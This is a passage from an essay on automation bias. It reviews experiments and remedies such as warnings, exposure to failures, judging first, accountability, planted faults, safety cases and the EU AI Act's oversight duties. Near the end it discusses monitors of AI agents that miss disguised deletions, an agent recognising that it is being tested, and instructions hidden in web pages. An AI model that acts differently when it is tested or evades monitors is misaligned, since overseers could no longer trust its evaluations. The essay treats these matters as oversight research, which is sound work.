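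The images without a box are the closest to a pass, and none of the warnings measurably reduced misses on them. This may be because people who are warned can ignore a red box, but have nothing to ignore when there is no box. The experiments had no group with neutral instructions, so the second result could mean that encouragement did harm rather than that the warning helped.

People who ignore the aid also fail to read it accurately. In the second experiment, half of all the images contained a cancer, but only 21% of those without a box did. A missing box was therefore evidence that a cancer was less likely, and anyone who followed the instruction to ignore the aid didn't use that evidence.

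More specific information may work better. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which people chose suitable candidates more often when they knew the AI's error rates and built-in biases. Showing ratings on several factors instead of a single score from zero to five also helped. Separate results might help with safety tests too, since a manager who sees a result for each hazard might notice that one is missing, while an overall score hides the gap. But stating a test's scope plainly is not always enough. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew how little the automatic checks covered and still missed most of the hidden faults.

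Another option is to warn people about automation bias itself. Skitka tried this in her second study, where some students learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for students who had the normal training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly help, and nor did adding the word "Verify" to every message. (AI code reviewers also seem to need more than an instruction, since they improved most reliably when checking each claim was a separate task.)

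None of this reduced omission errors. It is fairly obvious why the "Verify" label failed, since it appeared only when the aid announced something. The failure of the lessons on automation bias is more discouraging, because they told students to watch the gauges when the aid was silent. However, omission errors were already rarer than commission errors, which left less room for improvement.

### Letting people see it fail

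In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it can. They had 23 engineering students use the simulated life-support system described earlier, and told them all that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure the students noticed. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, and the aid correctly announced nine faults before missing one.

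| | Told that the aid might fail | Told, and saw it miss faults in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault the aid didn't announce | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault the aid didn't announce | 22% | 18% |

This remedy had the largest effect of any here on how people respond to silence, but the experiment was small. The percentages for the first fault probably stand for eight of ten students and two of eleven. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it can't show whether the effect would last a month.

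The group that had only heard about failures caught up after the aid missed a single fault. This suggests that people learn the same lesson from a failure at work as from one in training, though a failure at work may hurt someone. Their earlier trust was understandable, because they had seen the aid announce 19 faults in a row, which is compatible with any miss rate up to about 15%. Checking less would have been sensible if the true rate had been 1%, but the students couldn't tell whether it was.

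What the students had learned didn't carry over to the aid's diagnoses. At the end of the session, the aid announced a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but Bahner and colleagues report that the students didn't check the system any more often while the aid was silent.

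Bahner and colleagues welcome this finding because it means people can adjust their trust in each function separately. They conclude that training should include failures of every function. The finding is less encouraging for over-reading, because if seeing a missed alarm doesn't make people doubt a diagnosis from the same aid, it probably won't make them think about hazards the aid was never built to detect. Trainers would have to include some of those hazards too and let people discover that the aid doesn't warn of them, which these experiments didn't try.

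The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, and says that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", because 18% of the students who had seen the aid fail still missed an unannounced fault. But a fall in misses from 80% to 18% would be well worth having if it held up in a larger experiment.

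### Deciding before the machine does

If people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, its all-clear can't influence their search. In the experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when they examined the mammogram before seeing the software's marks than when the marks were there from the start.

According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a technical review, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the software's marks, and forbids them to dismiss something suspicious because the software didn't mark it. Under these rules, the software can add to the radiologist's findings, but a missing mark can't cancel a recall.

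The review cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers on their own and the software found 40. The software's marks led the radiologists to the other eight, an increase of 19.5%, and the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Since 41 and eight make 49, the radiologists must have found all nine cancers that the software missed, which are the kind the rule protects. They might have found some of the nine even with the marks on screen from the start, so the figures don't show how many would have been missed without the rule. The figures also leave out cancers that both missed.

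The main drawback is the time it takes. Radiologists first read the whole image unaided and then go through the marks, 97.4% of which they rejected in the same study. People may also dislike the procedure. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs with 199 people. One asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, and another made people wait for the suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the designs tested than when they were simply shown each suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. If employers let staff choose their own tools, staff will probably avoid the most effective ones.

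Judging first should also help with hazards the check doesn't cover, provided the person looks for them. But the person still knows the check exists, even when its result is hidden. A code reviewer who believes an automated scan handles security may not look for security problems when judging first. Someone supervising an AI agent that takes 10,000 actions can judge only a sample first, or the few actions with the most serious consequences.

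### Making people answer for the result

In Skitka's first study, students who felt the aid was responsible for watching the gauges made more omission errors (correlation 0.44). If that feeling causes these errors, holding people accountable for the result should reduce them.

How accurately people read a pass seems to depend on what they are held accountable for. In a later experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held different groups of students accountable for different parts of the simulated flying task. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, didn't have this benefit. People presumably put effort into what they are judged on, so a company that judges its reviewers on how many changes they approve each day shouldn't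 expect careful reviews.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, where 52 students identified targets with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not if they were accountable for their performance.

Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because the experimenters' demands added little to what airlines and passengers already expect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. Their sense of responsibility may have made them careful, or it may just be more common among careful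 pilots.

In the hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help either. Telling people they are responsible may not be enough if nobody will ask them to justify the decision.

Holding people accountable should help when they save effort or leave part of the job to the machine, but it helps much less when they are wrong about what the check covers. Northwest's training manager, for example, would have answered in good faith that the MD-82's fail light would show a loss of power.

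### A likelihood instead of a green mark

A green mark looks the same whether the system passed easily or only just. A graded display shows how likely a hazard is, as a number or as one of several levels, so that people can save their effort for the doubtful cases.

In the worked example with full coverage, 9,075 systems passed and 50 of them were hazardous. If the display shows only that a system passed, the supervisor can only assign every system the same 0.55% chance of a hazard. Suppose the display instead divides the passes into 900 "borderline" and 8,175 "clear" ones, and 40 of the 50 hazards are among the borderline ones. A borderline system then has a 4.4% chance of a hazard and a clear one has a 0.12% chance. If searching is worthwhile above 1%, as in the earlier example, the supervisor should search only the borderline systems.

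With 40% coverage, most of this advantage disappears because most systems with an uncovered hazard will look clear. The chance of a hazard is then about 4.8% for a borderline system and 3.1% for a clear one, and both are worth searching. If the display still showed 0.12% for the clear systems, that figure would be too low by a factor of about 25. A graded signal can therefore help people read a pass more accurately for the hazards the check covers, but a precise number could make them more confident about the hazards it doesn't cover.

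The evidence that finer-grained results help people is mixed, even for problems the check does test for. In their experiments on collision warnings, Wickens and Colcombe also compared a three-level warning with a two-level one and found no benefit from the extra level, though they thought likelihood displays deserved more research. People who are busy with another task may not have time to use a finer distinction.

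### Planting faults to find out

These remedies would be easier to judge if organisations measured how often their staff miss things. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that they caught or missed an artificial threat. This gives the airport a detection rate for each screener, and gives screeners practice and feedback on a hazard they might otherwise never see.

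Planted faults also affect the performance they are meant to measure. People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005. Projected threats make targets more common, which probably keeps screeners more alert. But the share of projected threats that screeners catch is a fair guide to how many real ones they catch only if both kinds are about equally hard to see and screeners can't recognise the projected ones as artificial.

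To measure over-reading, an organisation would have to plant faults that the check doesn't cover. Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent for destructive commands and data leaks, but doesn't check whether its calculations are right. Researchers could plant wrong calculations in the agent's work, along with disguised deletions that the monitor is known to miss. A random half of the supervisors would see that the monitor had raised no alert, and the others would do the same job without seeing the monitor's output.

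It may be reasonable for supervisors who see the all-clear to miss more of the deletions, because the monitor checks for deletions and an all-clear is some evidence that there are none. The all-clear is no evidence about calculation errors, so an ideal supervisor would miss no more of those than without it. They might miss fewer, since they could spend less time on deletions and more on arithmetic. Any increase in missed calculation errors would directly measure the harm from reading the pass too broadly or from looking less carefully because of it. To separate those two causes, the researchers would also have to ask the supervisors what they thought the monitor covered.

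Such a study would need about 360 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of wrong calculations that supervisors miss, from 30% without the all-clear to 40% with it. It would need more if each supervisor judged several faults, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

Some airports may already have much of the data for a test on real passengers' bags. They add images of guns and knives to X-rays of the bags, and some of them use software that looks only for explosives. Researchers could compare how often screeners find the added guns and knives with the software on and off. The comparison would be most informative if the airport switched the software on and off at random, but security rules might not allow that.

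Outside airports, someone also has to make sure the planted fault does no damage. If a reviewer misses a bug planted in a program and nobody removes it, it becomes a real bug.

### Writing down what a pass covers

A better document might prevent the reader's mistake, which planted faults only measure after it has happened. Some misleading signals can also be removed, as the browser padlock was. For an AI evaluation, the usual proposal is a safety case that sets out the scope of each test and the evidence that would defeat the claim based on it. The entry for a file-handling test might read:

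| Part of the entry | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | On tasks like these, the agent deletes files outside its project at most 1% of the time |
| Tested | 300 tasks on the March version, without internet access, and no such deletions |
| Not tested | Later versions, and instructions hidden in web pages |
| Would defeat the claim | A planted deletion that the graders missed, or signs that the agent recognised the test |

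The line on what nobody tested is meant to alert the reader to hazards outside the coverage, which a green mark can't do. The line on defeating evidence describes findings that would undermine the result. With it, a manager who hears in May that the agent seems to recognise tests will know which claim to stop relying on, without having to remember how the result came about.

Getting people to read the full entry is difficult. Barrett and colleagues spent three months, part-time, on DeepMind's safety case, but an executive with ten minutes may look only for the conclusion. A long document can also reassure people just by being long. Researchers could easily test this by giving some managers the full entry and others only the word "passed", then asking both groups what they would still want to check.

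### A legal duty to remain aware

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In 2026, the EU postponed this duty along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the amendments entered into force on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

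*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the duty for requiring only awareness, when the causes of the bias often lie in the system's design and the conditions of its use. It also objects that the duty falls on the provider, although the organisation using the system decides how many cases an overseer handles in an hour. The experiments mostly support the first criticism. Skitka's lessons on automation bias didn't reduce omission errors, so a provider could comply by adding a paragraph to the manual without changing how people respond when the system raises no alert.

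The best reply is that the Act requires more than awareness. Article 14(4)(a) also requires overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly, which is much closer to knowing what a check covers. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could reasonably read these duties together and ask whether overseers have ever seen the system fail.

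It is uncertain whether regulators will do so, because the AI Act doesn't specify how to test an overseer's awareness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the state of research on the bias. Those standards could require providers to show that overseers catch planted failures, including ones outside the system's coverage, and this would be far easier to verify than awareness.
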